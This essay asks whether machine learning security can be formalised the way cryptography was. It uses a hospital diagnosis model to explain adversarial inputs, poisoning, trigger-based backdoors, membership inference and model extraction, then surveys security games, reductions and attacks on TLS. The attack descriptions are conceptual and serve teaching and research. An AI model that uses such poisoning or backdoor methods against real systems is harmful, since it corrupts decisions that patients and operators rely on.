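# Can machine learning security be formalised as cryptography was?

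## The claim about cryptography, and the attacks on machine learning it concerns

Machine learning security is the study of how an attacker can make a learned system misbehave or extract secrets from it, and what designers can do in response. Cryptographers, who have dealt with attackers for much longer, specify exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a break, then try to prove that no attacker with realistic computing power can succeed. Researchers in machine learning security have mostly worked by experiment: someone proposes a defence, and it stands until someone else defeats it. Could they work as cryptographers do, and would it help them as much?

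Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, raised the question in an October 2018 keynote at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, and wrote the talk up as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018). In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) start from a similar account of cryptography's history, in which heuristic designs came before formal definitions, and try to develop such definitions for AI systems.

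### Training, inference and the main attacks

Take a hospital that wants a program to read a patient's record and return one of three answers: diabetes, anorexia or healthy. (Papernot used nearly this example himself in a panel talk, for which the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* is the record.) Nobody writes the rules by hand. The hospital collects old records, each with the diagnosis a doctor gave, and picks a family of functions $h_\theta(x)$. Here $x$ is a record as a list of numbers, such as age, weight and blood test results, and $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training is the search for values of $\theta$ that bring the function's answers close to the doctors'. More exactly, the training algorithm pushes down the average loss over the $n$ training records,

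$$\hat r(h_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(h_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the doctor's diagnosis and $l$ is larger the worse the prediction. After that the parameters stay fixed and the hospital runs the model on new patients, which is inference. To find out how good the model is, the hospital holds some records back from training and counts how many the model gets right.

That count is good evidence about future patients as long as they come from the same probability distribution as past ones. Papernot points out that almost all machine learning algorithms rest on this assumption, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that satisfy it. The count is also only an average. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), notes that a model could in principle score 100% and still be wrong on a great many inputs, provided those inputs have no chance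 of occurring naturally. An attacker can supply those inputs deliberately. A standard classifier also divides its confidence among the answers on its list and has to pick one even when none fits, as with Papernot's example of a patient whose only complaint is nearsightedness.

An *adversarial input* is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a trained model err. The usual way to find one is training turned around. During training, the algorithm computes how the loss changes as the parameters change, and moves the parameters so as to lower it. The attacker computes how the loss changes as the *record* changes, and moves the record so as to raise it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

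$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the loss used in training. Every number in the record shifts by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever hurts more. Papernot and colleagues cite a result on images of handwritten digits in which a model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way. In the hospital, a few blood values might move by less than the error of the laboratory's instruments, and a diabetic would come out healthy.

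*Poisoning* happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data to change the resulting model, for instance by getting into the hospital's archive and relabelling diabetics as healthy. This requires some access, but attackers have tried it outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

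A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs containing a trigger, and poisoning is one way to plant it. Suppose the attacker adds records to the training data that all contain the same meaningless billing code and are all labelled "healthy". The model learns to associate the code with that label but works normally on other records, so the hospital's test on held-back records finds nothing wrong. Anyone who can add the code to a patient's record can then make the model label that patient healthy.

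The remaining two attacks try to extract secret information. *Membership inference* means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so one widely used attack, described by Vassilev and colleagues, guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below the average loss on the training records. If the hospital trained its model on patients from a study of a rare disease, anyone who learns that your neighbour's record was in the training data also learns your neighbour's diagnosis. *Model extraction* means stealing a model by copying it. The attacker sends records to the model, collects its answers and uses them to train a copy. The copy will not be exact, but it may perform about as well, and the attacker can use it to craft adversarial inputs, which often work on the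 original too.

### Papernot's argument

The argument from cryptography has four steps.

1. Cryptography made a lot of progress once researchers had identified the security game, including the attacker's capabilities and goals, and defined it formally.
2. Cryptographers express their systems, for the most part, in mathematics, and this makes it easier to analyse the systems' security formally.
3. A large part of the architectures and algorithms of machine learning is mathematics as well.
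4. So the security and privacy goals of machine learning may be easier to specify formally than those of ordinary computer systems.

Papernot phrases the last step as a question. He supports the first step with one example, the protocols that protect web traffic. He traces them from SSL to TLS 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, and says that the growing use of provable guarantees and formal analysis improved the security of TLS 1.3.

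He also names a possible obstacle to this conclusion, the lack of precise generalisation bounds in machine learning. A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. An engineer can prove from the description of an encryption algorithm that decryption recovers every message. With the hospital's model, the engineer can compute the answer for any given record but has no comparably sharp theorem about how often the answers will be right next year. Sharper bounds of the usual kind might still not be enough, because they cover only average loss on data from the same distribution as the training data, and the attacks above exploit both restrictions.

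Step 4 follows less directly from step 3 than it appears to. A system written in mathematics is easier to reason about once somebody has stated a requirement, but the mathematics does not supply that requirement. A program that sorts a list may have ugly code, yet its requirement fits on one line: the output has the same items as the input, in order. The diagnosis model is entirely arithmetic, but nobody has a formula for who has diabetes, which is why the hospital trained a model. Ordinary programs are formal objects too, so cryptography may differ from them more in having mathematical goals than in having mathematical algorithms.

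The two records of Papernot's argument differ on step 1. In his own write-up, he claims that cryptography "made a lot of progress" once the game had a definition. In the National Academies record of his panel talk, he notes that "progress was not made in the field of cryptography until" someone had formally specified how attackers and defenders interact. That wording is a paraphrase by the workshop's rapporteurs, Johnson and Grumbling (2019), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*. They and the Academies take responsibility for the text, so the milder version is the better guide to what he thinks. The milder version requires only that formal definitions helped a good deal, while the stronger one makes them a precondition of progress and would be refuted by a single real advance that came before them. The stronger version would also suggest that work on machine learning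 security is close to pointless until somebody finds the right definition. Papernot clearly doesn't believe that, since much of his write-up is about what to do in the meantime, such as keeping audit logs and screening a model's answers before users see them.

### The requirement nobody can write down

Papernot's informal policy for security, as opposed to privacy, is that a system should accurately model exactly the task its designers built it for. This involves three demands. The implementation should be correct, with no numerical instabilities, for example. The system should solve the task, which means predicting correctly on all valid inputs. And it should solve *only* that task, so it should contain no backdoors or other corrupted logic from poisoned data. Papernot concedes that no one knows how to formalise these demands "with precise semantics while avoiding ambiguity". Semantics here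 means the rule that determines exactly which systems satisfy the policy.

His slides for a later version of the talk, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2019), list this as an open problem. They also state the corresponding goal for privacy, that what the system learns should not reflect any private information. For that goal he gives a formal counterpart, differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. The only exact security policy on the slides is a limit on the size of the change an attacker may make to an image, and he calls it a toy.

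Correct implementation is the least troublesome part of the informal policy, because the hospital's engineers can compare the code with the algorithm it is meant to carry out. Solving the task is harder, since the only standard of correctness in the data is what doctors wrote down, and doctors make mistakes. The requirement that the model solve only its task is the strangest. If the record with the attacker's billing code is a valid input, a model that wrongly answers "healthy" has already failed to solve the task, and the word "only" adds nothing. If the record is not valid, nobody has specified what the model should do with it, and it is hard to see what "healthy" violates.

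Either way, someone has to say which inputs are "valid", and Papernot grants, in discussing verification, that the set of valid inputs is often poorly defined. He adds that machine learning is used partly to find out what that set is. You can define an image as a grid of numbers within a certain range, but nearly all such grids look like static rather than natural images. The hospital has the same problem. Its software can reject a record with a negative weight, but it has no rule that picks out the records a real patient could have.

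### Threat model, specification, mechanism, proof

Discussions of machine learning security often run together four things that cryptographers keep apart.

A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. For the hospital, it might describe an insurance clerk who wants to know whether a certain applicant was in the training data, doesn't know the model's parameters, and can send the model ten thousand records and see the probabilities it returns. A *specification* is a requirement precise enough to determine whether any given system meets it. For example, it might require that if half the people the clerk asks about were in the training data, no strategy available to the clerk gives the right answer more than 51% of the time. A *mechanism* is whatever the hospital does to meet the specification, such as adding random noise during training,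 capping the number of queries, or returning the diagnosis without the probabilities. A *proof* is an argument that the mechanism meets the specification against every attacker the threat model allows, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

These distinctions are easy to lose. "Robust against attackers who know the parameters" gives part of a threat model but no specification. "We used adversarial training", which means putting adversarial inputs into the training data with their correct labels, describes a mechanism. A good score against known attacks is a test result, and Papernot gives an example of how such results can mislead. Adversarial training often leaves a model whose gradients (the derivatives an attacker would follow) no longer lead to adversarial inputs. The attack used in training then fails, so the defence appears to work, but the adversarial inputs still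 exist. An attacker can find them using a different model and then use them against the defended one.

A sound proof guarantees only what its specification covers. Differential privacy has proofs, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that these proofs don't guarantee the hospital any protection against model extraction, because the definition concerns the training data and not the model.

Much of the careful early work in the field went into threat models. Papernot and colleagues sort published attacks at inference time into a grid. The rows describe what the attacker has: knowledge of the model or none, direct control of the input or only indirect influence on it (such as holding a printed picture up to a camera), and access to the training data or not. The columns describe what the attacker wants, which may be to cause any wrong answer, to cause a particular wrong answer, to learn whether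 an example was in the training data, or to extract the training data or the model. The grid is useful, if only because two researchers can use it to check whether they have the same attacker in mind.

But suppose the clerk guesses membership correctly 53 times in 100, when coin flips would get about 50 right. Knowing the attack's cell in the grid (no knowledge of the model, free queries, membership) doesn't help us decide whether the hospital's model is broken, but the specification above does. If 53% is the clerk's true long-run rate and not luck over a hundred guesses, the model fails, and anyone who applies the same specification has to agree. People can openly dispute the choice of 51%, but that dispute is about what the hospital should require.

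Nine years after that survey, Vassilev and colleagues give a much finer taxonomy and make their own comparison with cryptography. They write that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that people adopt most defences because they appear to work. The benchmark is slightly odd, because an information-theoretic proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and most cryptography in everyday use has no such proof either. The proofs it does have cover attackers with limited computing power and, as Villa and colleagues describe the method, tie the security of a system to a well-studied computational problem. Even a proof of this more modest kind would be a large step for the hospital. Like an information-theoretic proof, it needs an exact statement of what the attacker must not achieve. Such statements exist for membership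 inference. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have defined success at it by a game modelled on those in cryptography, in which the attacker faces a challenger and has to determine whether a target record was used to train the model.

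## What a security definition in cryptography contains

Cryptographers developed games of this kind to define exactly what it means for encryption to keep a message secret. Some researchers in machine learning security take that work as their standard. In the lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) asked whether threat models for adversarial inputs could become as precise as those of cryptography. He described the field at the time as "pre-Shannon", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

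### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon gave an exact definition of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). According to Diffie (2015), the definition goes back to a classified report of 1945.

Suppose the hospital sends a clinic one patient's diagnosis, encrypted under a secret key that the two share. An eavesdropper who knows the clinic's statistics may already think there is a 70% chance that the message is "healthy". The encryption has perfect secrecy if the right figure is still 70% after the eavesdropper has seen the ciphertext, which is the encrypted message. The same has to hold for every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$:

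$$\Pr[M = m \mid C = c] = \Pr[M = m].$$

Computing power doesn't help an attacker here, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message. The one-time pad meets this definition. Its key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Every ciphertext is then equally likely, whatever the message was.

The drawback is that the key must be at least as long as the message, and a counting argument shows that no cleverer scheme can avoid this. For any ciphertext $c$ that the eavesdropper might see, each possible message must have at least one key that encrypts it to $c$, since otherwise the eavesdropper could rule that message out. But no single key can encrypt two different messages to $c$, because the clinic must be able to decrypt $c$ with the key. So there are at least as many keys as messages, and if the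 messages are $n$ bits long, the keys need at least $n$ bits too. Reusing a key doesn't help, since two messages under one key amount to one message of twice the length. Before the hospital can send a one-gigabyte scan, it has to get a gigabyte of key to the clinic in secret.

### Semantic security

Everyday encryption uses short keys, so it can't be perfectly secret, and an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Any definition that such encryption can meet has to limit the attacker's computing power. The obvious definition is that nobody can feasibly recover the message from the ciphertext. Diffie and Hellman's public-key encryption relied on roughly this idea. It lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a secret can decrypt. Its basic component is a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without the secret.

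Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, objected that being hard to invert is a much weaker property than secrecy. A function might be hard to invert on random numbers but easy to invert on English sentences. It might also hide the message as a whole but still reveal half of its bits. Their example was a protocol for playing poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Lipton had pointed out that a player could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden.

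*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gives a full definition of its own notion of security, *semantic security*. Roughly, anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about the message from the ciphertext could also have been worked out without it. To make this exact, Goldwasser and Micali compare an adversary's chances of guessing $f(m)$ with and without the ciphertext. Here $m$ is a message drawn from a distribution that the adversary knows, and $f$ is some function of it, such as "does this patient have diabetes?"

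- If the adversary sees nothing, the best strategy is to name the most probable value of $f$, which is right with some probability $p$.
- If the adversary sees an encryption of $m$, and has even been free to choose $f$, it may do better.

The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than $p$ in the second situation. When 70% of patients don't have diabetes, an eavesdropper who always guesses "no" is right 70% of the time without learning anything from the ciphertext. The function $f$ can be any function, even one that no computer can evaluate, so nobody has to list which facts about a message need protection.

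Semantic security is awkward to check because it covers every distribution of messages and every $f$. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave another definition, now usually called *indistinguishability*, which requires that no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. They proved that any scheme with this property is semantically secure. A long proof of the converse came later. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) proves both directions in about a page by slightly changing the definition of semantic security to allow only functions $f$ for which an efficient program can check a claimed value.

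One direction is nearly immediate. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of $m_0$ and $m_1$ apart. Let the message be $m_0$ or $m_1$, each with probability one half, and let $f(m_0) = 0$ and $f(m_1) = 1$. The adversary can then guess the value of $f$ better than it could without the ciphertext.

For the other direction, suppose a program guesses $f(m)$ from the ciphertext with probability $p + \delta$. Draw two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ independently, take an encryption of one of them, and run the program on it. If its answer equals $f(m_0)$ but not $f(m_1)$, guess that the ciphertext contains $m_0$. If the answer fits only $m_1$, guess $m_1$, and in any other case flip a coin. The program's answer fits the message that is really inside with probability at least $p + \delta$. The other message has no connection with the ciphertext, so the answer fits it with probability at most $p$. The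 guess is therefore right with probability at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p + \delta) + (1 - p)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}.$$

Since this is an average over pairs of messages, at least one pair must match or exceed it, so the scheme fails indistinguishability. An edge of 1% in guessing $f$ becomes an edge of 0.5% in telling messages apart. According to Dodis and Ruhl, the edge in the original proof shrank to about its square, which would be 0.01% here.

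Andrew Yao had proposed a further definition, and all three turned out to be equivalent. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, calls them "very different", so their equivalence is some evidence that they capture a real concept rather than an accident of wording, but not that the concept covers every danger. Goldwasser and Micali assume an adversary who only eavesdrops. Security against an adversary who can also get ciphertexts of its choice decrypted requires a stronger definition.

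### The chosen-plaintext game

Most cryptographers now state indistinguishability as a security game, an exact procedure in which an adversary interacts with a system and either wins or loses. The game below is for encryption with a shared key. A *challenger* runs the system, and the adversary may be any program.

1. The challenger generates a key $K$ and flips a coin to get a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1. It keeps both to itself.
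2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, $M_0$ and $M_1$, and sends them to the challenger.
3. The challenger encrypts $M_b$ under $K$ and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary may repeat steps 2 and 3 with new pairs, choosing each pair in the light of the ciphertexts so far. The bit $b$ stays the same throughout.
5. The adversary outputs a bit $b'$ and wins if $b' = b$.

The adversary's *advantage* is how much better it does than a coin flip, on a scale where 0 means no better and 1 means always right:

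$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \Pr[b' = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[b' = 1 \mid b = 0] = 2\Pr[b' = b] - 1.$$

Mihir Bellare's lecture slides present the values of $b$ as two worlds, Left and Right, and define the advantage as the difference in how often the adversary outputs 1 in each.

Few real eavesdroppers can choose the messages they intercept, though someone who visits the hospital with a made-up complaint has some influence over what it sends to the clinic. Cryptographers deliberately define a stronger attacker, because a scheme that is secure in this game is also secure against any weaker attacker of the same type.

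The rule that the two messages must have equal length makes the definition easier to meet. Longer messages generally have longer ciphertexts, so without the rule an adversary could submit a short message and a long one and win by checking the length of the ciphertext. "Diabetes" and "anorexia" have eight letters each and "healthy" has seven, so if the hospital encrypts the bare word, an eavesdropper may learn from the length alone which patients are well. The encryption would still meet the definition, so the hospital would have to pad its messages to a common length to prevent this.

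### Why deterministic encryption loses

An encryption scheme is deterministic if encrypting the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An adversary can win the game against any such scheme, however strong it is otherwise.

The adversary submits the pair ("anorexia", "anorexia"). The reply is an encryption of "anorexia" whatever $b$ is. The adversary then submits ("diabetes", "diabetes") and gets an encryption of "diabetes". It next submits ("anorexia", "diabetes") and compares the reply with the two ciphertexts it already has. One of them matches, which reveals $b$. The adversary is right every time, so its advantage is 1.

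The scheme is broken even though this adversary learned nothing about the key and couldn't decrypt anything else. If the hospital sends one diagnosis per patient under a fixed key, an eavesdropper can see which patients have the same diagnosis, and learning it for one patient reveals it for everyone in that group. The attack is even easier in public-key encryption, because the adversary can encrypt both candidates itself. Goldwasser and Micali note that RSA, the best-known public-key scheme of the time, fails for this reason when applied directly to messages. The remedy is to make encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

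### The parts of the definition

Villa and colleagues describe a modern definition as a set of algorithms with a notion of correctness and a game that defines security. The table splits the game into further parts because a definition can be wrong in any of them.

| Part | In the chosen-plaintext game | Why the definition needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and their interfaces | Key generation, encryption and decryption, with the inputs and outputs of each | It would otherwise be unclear which systems the definition applies to |
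| Correctness without an adversary | Decrypting a ciphertext under the right key gives back the message | A program that returned random bits would otherwise count as secure encryption |
| The adversary's access | Encryptions of messages it chooses, but not the key | An adversary with the key could simply decrypt |
| Winning condition | The adversary's bit equals the challenger's | Two people watching the same game must agree on who won |
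| Exclusion of trivial wins | Both messages in a pair have the same length | Practical schemes would otherwise all fail, for a reason nobody means to forbid |
| Baseline | A coin flip | Lucky guesses would otherwise count as attacks |
| Quantifier | Every efficient adversary | Surviving a list of known attacks would otherwise be enough |

Designers of definitions most often vary the adversary's access. Evans lists attackers who only intercept ciphertexts, those who can have messages encrypted, and those who can have ciphertexts decrypted. Changing the access usually creates new trivial wins. For example, an adversary with access to decryption could submit the ciphertext it is trying to identify, so the definition forbids this.

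Correctness is easy to overlook because encryption meets it cleanly. In a textbook chapter, Bellare and Rogaway require that whenever encryption returns a ciphertext, decryption recovers the message with probability one. The requirement can be stated in one line because it only compares the decrypted message with the original.

The same is true of the winning condition, and nothing in the table refers to what a message means. *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a chapter of an online course textbook, treats every message as a string of bits, whether it began as text or an image. A challenger can run the game without knowing that "diabetes" is a disease. Semantic security, despite its name, also avoids the question of meaning, because it requires that the adversary learn *nothing* from the ciphertext beyond what the rules allow. Someone who wanted to protect only the medically sensitive part of a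 message would have to define "medically sensitive", and the security definition would lose most of its precision.

### Hardness assumptions and reductions

Nobody can test a scheme against every efficient adversary, so claiming that it is secure against all of them requires a proof. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme shows how cryptographers construct such a proof.

The scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product $n$, together with a number $y$ that is not a square modulo $n$ (no number multiplied by itself leaves remainder $y$ on division by $n$). For each bit, the sender picks a random $x$ and sends $x^2 \bmod n$ for a 0 or $yx^2 \bmod n$ for a 1. With the toy values $n = 77$ and $y = 6$, $x = 10$ turns 0 into 23 and 1 into 61, while $x = 5$ turns 0 into 25 and 1 into 73. The receiver knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ and can quickly check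 whether a number is a square modulo each prime. Anyone else has to tell squares from non-squares modulo $n$ without knowing the factors of $n$, and the receiver chooses $y$ so that the standard quick test doesn't separate them.

Goldwasser and Micali point out that Gauss discussed this problem in 1801, but no efficient method for solving it was known in 1982. The scheme's *hardness assumption* is that no such method exists. A *reduction* then proves that any efficient attack on the scheme could be turned into an efficient method for solving the problem.

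Suppose a program outputs 1 more often on encryptions of message $s$ than on encryptions of message $t$, by a margin of $\epsilon$. If the messages differ in $d$ bits, we can change $s$ into $t$ in $d$ steps, one bit at a time. The frequency with which the program outputs 1 changes by $\epsilon$ over those steps, so at least one step changes it by at least $\epsilon/d$. We can find such a step by encrypting the message at each stage many times and recording how often the program outputs 1. Now suppose we have a number $z$ that might or might not be a square. We encrypt the message from that step as usual, but put $z$ where the encryption of the changing bit would go. The result encrypts one of the step's two messages if $z$ is a square and the other if it isn't, so the program's output predicts better than chance whether $z$ is a square. By a further theorem in the 1984 paper, even a small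 advantage of this kind would contradict the assumption.

This argument uses only the program's outputs, so it also covers unknown attacks. A successful attack would refute the assumption, which is about arithmetic, not encryption.

The guarantee is conditional. Goldwasser and Micali explain that they didn't aim for an unconditional one because complexity theory had not yet proved even a modest lower bound on the difficulty of a single natural problem of the relevant type. By accepting the assumption, they could prove secrecy for public-key encryption. Public-key encryption cannot meet Shannon's definition, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could factor $n$.

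A reduction can also be valid without protecting the messages people actually send. Michael Rabin's scheme encrypts $m$ as $m^2 \bmod n$, and Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt even a small fraction of all ciphertexts could factor $n$. They would square a random number $i$ and decrypt the result to get a square root. There are four roots, and half the time the one returned is neither $i$ nor $-i$, in which case it and $i$ together reveal a factor. But real messages are a vanishingly small share of the numbers below $n$. Suppose a program can take square roots only when the root is an English sentence. Given the square of a random $i$, it almost never finds a root, and given the square of a sentence, it returns the same sentence, which reveals no factor. An eavesdropper could use it to read all the hospital's mail and still be unable to factor $n$. Rabin's theorem doesn't rule this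 out because it applies to messages spread over all the numbers below $n$.

### How small an advantage has to be

With a short key the advantage can't be exactly zero, because an adversary can guess the key and be right with some tiny probability. The usual definition therefore requires the advantage of every efficient adversary to be *negligible*. Let $k$ be the security parameter, typically the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $k$, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$. With these definitions, an efficient adversary whose attack has a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance after repeating it as often as its time allows.

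The weakness is in the word "eventually", because a scheme could meet the definition and still be breakable at every key length that anyone uses. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) addresses this by deriving explicit bounds on an adversary's success. It compares four definitions of security against chosen-plaintext attack, all equivalent up to polynomial factors, and finds that some are stronger than others when those factors are counted. It also analyses cipher block chaining, then the most popular way of encrypting long messages, and gives attacks that match its bounds, so nobody can improve those bounds much. The hospital's 51% limit on the insurance clerk is an explicit requirement of this kind, and it allows an advantage of 0.02.

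### Comparing a real system with an ideal one

Each game tests one property, and a system may need several. The one-time pad has perfect secrecy, but an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. If the last bit records whether the clinic should start treatment, the attacker can reverse the decision without learning what it was. According to Bellare and Rogaway, cryptographers usually imagine an ideal channel between sender and receiver, accept that they can't reproduce all of it, and derive a few goals from it, starting with privacy and authenticity. Each goal then gets its own game, but someone has to notice if a goal has been left out.

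The alternative is to keep the ideal channel in the definition. This channel is like a trusted courier who takes the message from the hospital and hands it to the clinic unchanged. An attacker can learn the message's length and stop the courier, but can do nothing else. A real protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker on it, there is an efficient attacker on the courier, called a *simulator*, that produces the same effects. The effects count as the same if no efficient observer who supplies the messages and sees the results can tell whether the protocol or the courier is in use. An attacker can therefore do no more against a secure protocol than against the courier. A protocol that allows the bit-flipping attack fails this test, because nobody can make the courier deliver an altered message.

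Ran Canetti's universal composability framework, from 2001, is the best-known version. Its observer represents everything else running alongside the protocol and can communicate with the attacker throughout. This stronger requirement let Canetti prove a *composition* theorem, under which guarantees for the parts yield a guarantee for the whole. If a hospital records system is secure when it uses the ideal courier, it remains secure when engineers replace the courier with any protocol that meets the definition, and they don't need to analyse the whole system again.

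This kind of definition works only if someone can describe the ideal. An ideal channel takes a few lines to describe, because the courier only has to copy a message from one place to another and does not need to understand it. An ideal version of the hospital's diagnosis model, however, would have to return the correct diagnosis.

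## Whether formal definitions made cryptography advance

Public-key encryption was invented before Goldwasser and Micali formally defined security for encryption in 1982. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman turned it into a working scheme, RSA, the following year. The strong form of Papernot's premise, that cryptography made no progress until someone formally specified how attackers and defenders interact, is therefore false. Anyone who had insisted on starting from Shannon's definition, the best-known earlier one, would have concluded that public-key encryption was impossible.

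You could defend the strong form by saying that a scheme isn't progress until there is a reason to trust it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, comes close to this. He writes that before 1982 the only way to gain confidence in a scheme was for smart people to try to break it and fail. But he admits in a footnote that he is greatly simplifying the history, and he lists Diffie and Hellman's paper among those that helped lead to the definition.

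The weak form, that cryptography made a lot of progress once it had definitions, is harder to test because we can't observe how the field would have developed without them. The best available evidence is cases in which a definition changed what people did, made no difference, or misled them.

### Finding attacks without proofs

Rogaway says that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. He estimates that by 2004 about half the papers at the field's top conferences used definitions and proofs in Goldwasser and Micali's style. This shows that the method was popular, but not necessarily that it worked.

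He has better evidence from authenticated encryption, which is meant to keep messages private and prevent forgery. Practitioners had wanted this for decades, but nobody defined it until about 2000. Privacy and authenticity already had separate definitions. There are several ways to combine a mechanism for each, and some of them fail, but people had assumed that using both was enough. The definition of authenticated encryption consists of two games played by an adversary. In the first, the adversary chooses messages, receives either their encryptions or random strings of the same length, and has to tell which. In the second, it receives real encryptions of messages it chooses, and wins if it can produce a new ciphertext that the receiver will accept.

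Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway thinks he and the others succeeded where the agency's designers had failed because they understood the definition, which made the flaw fairly obvious. He is crediting a definition he helped to develop, and he might have found the flaw without it. But his explanation is plausible, because an attacker who knows the winning condition knows exactly what to aim for, including wins that look harmless, such as a forged ciphertext that decrypts to gibberish.

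Definitions can have flaws. Bellare and Rogaway defined security for protocols that set up session keys, the short-lived keys that protect a single conversation. Their definition required the adversary to wait until the end to make its test query, the one that decides whether it wins. Charles Rackoff then found an example showing that a protocol could meet this definition and still be unsafe for some applications, so Bellare and Rogaway dropped the restriction. Rogaway later argued in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) that people invent definitions rather than discover them.

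### Chosen-ciphertext security and the attack of 1998

The best evidence for the weak form is a definition that described a kind of attack years before anyone used it. Around 1990, Naor and Yung, and then Rackoff and Simon, defined security against an adversary that can get ciphertexts decrypted. In the stronger version, the adversary may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to read.

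RSA without padding fails this test at once. It encrypts a message $m$ as $c = m^e \bmod n$, where $e$ and $n$ are public. The adversary multiplies $c$ by $2^e$, which gives an encryption of $2m$:

$$2^e c \equiv (2m)^e \pmod n.$$

This is a different ciphertext, so the adversary may ask for its decryption. Dividing the answer by 2 modulo $n$ gives $m$.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded message using only a server's error messages. This answered an objection an engineer could reasonably have raised, that no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (Van der Merwe, 2018) describes the attack. SSL, the forerunner of TLS, had the browser choose a secret value, pad it to a fixed length and send it to the server encrypted with RSA. Correct padding always starts with the same two bytes, and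 a server that found anything else returned a distinctive error message. An attacker who had recorded the ciphertext $c$ of a padded value $m$ could multiply it by $s^e$ for some number $s$, send the result and see whether an error came back. If none did, $sm \bmod n$ had to start with those two bytes, so it lay in a known, narrow range. The attacker used each answer to choose the next $s$ until only one value of $m$ was left, and could then derive the keys for the whole connection.

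A scheme that met the definition would have resisted this attack, since the definition gives the adversary far more information than whether the padding is valid. But the definition had been available for years, and the designers of SSL had used the weak padding anyway. After the attack, the designers of TLS 1.0 kept the padding and told servers to continue with a random secret when it was wrong, so that the attacker would see no difference. Other researchers then found other observable differences, and van der Merwe lists several revivals of the attack. The designers of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 rejected OAEP, a more secure padding method, to stay compatible with older versions.

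*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) recounts how James Manger attacked one version of OAEP in 2001, using the kind of error message a server returned or the time decryption took to fail. Under the definition, every invalid ciphertext gets the same answer, "invalid", but a real server could respond in several ways that an attacker could tell apart.

### TLS before and after 2014

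In a chapter based on a paper she wrote with Kenneth Paterson, van der Merwe describes a cycle of design, release, break and patch for TLS 1.2 and earlier versions. She finds that the people who built and ran TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a design already in doubt on theoretical grounds.

One example involves cipher block chaining. Before encrypting each block of a message, the sender combines it with the previous ciphertext block, $C_i = E_K(M_i \oplus C_{i-1})$, where $\oplus$ is the bit-flipping operation of the one-time pad. The first block of a message has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper can see. Suppose the attacker wants to check a guess $G$ for an earlier block $M_i$, and knows that the next message will start from the value $V$. The attacker gets the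 victim to send the block $G \oplus C_{i-1} \oplus V$. The two copies of $V$ cancel, and the sender transmits

$$E_K(G \oplus C_{i-1} \oplus V \oplus V) = E_K(G \oplus C_{i-1}),$$

which equals $C_i$ exactly when the guess is right.

This strategy wins the chosen-plaintext game. Rogaway had made the underlying observation in 1995, but the designers of TLS 1.0 still adopted the method in 1999. They removed it in TLS 1.1 in 2006, though many servers still supported the old version. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo announced BEAST, another practical attack that had seemed to require an unrealistically powerful attacker. It used malicious JavaScript in the victim's browser to choose the plaintexts and recover login cookies.

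Some early warnings came from careful people who found serious flaws without formal definitions, and others ignored these warnings too. In 2002, John Kelsey pointed out that when data is compressed before encryption, its length can reveal something about the content, and the CRIME attack exploited this in TLS in 2012. In 1996, Wagner and Schneier examined SSL closely and found an early version of another family of attacks, which came back in 2015 as Logjam.

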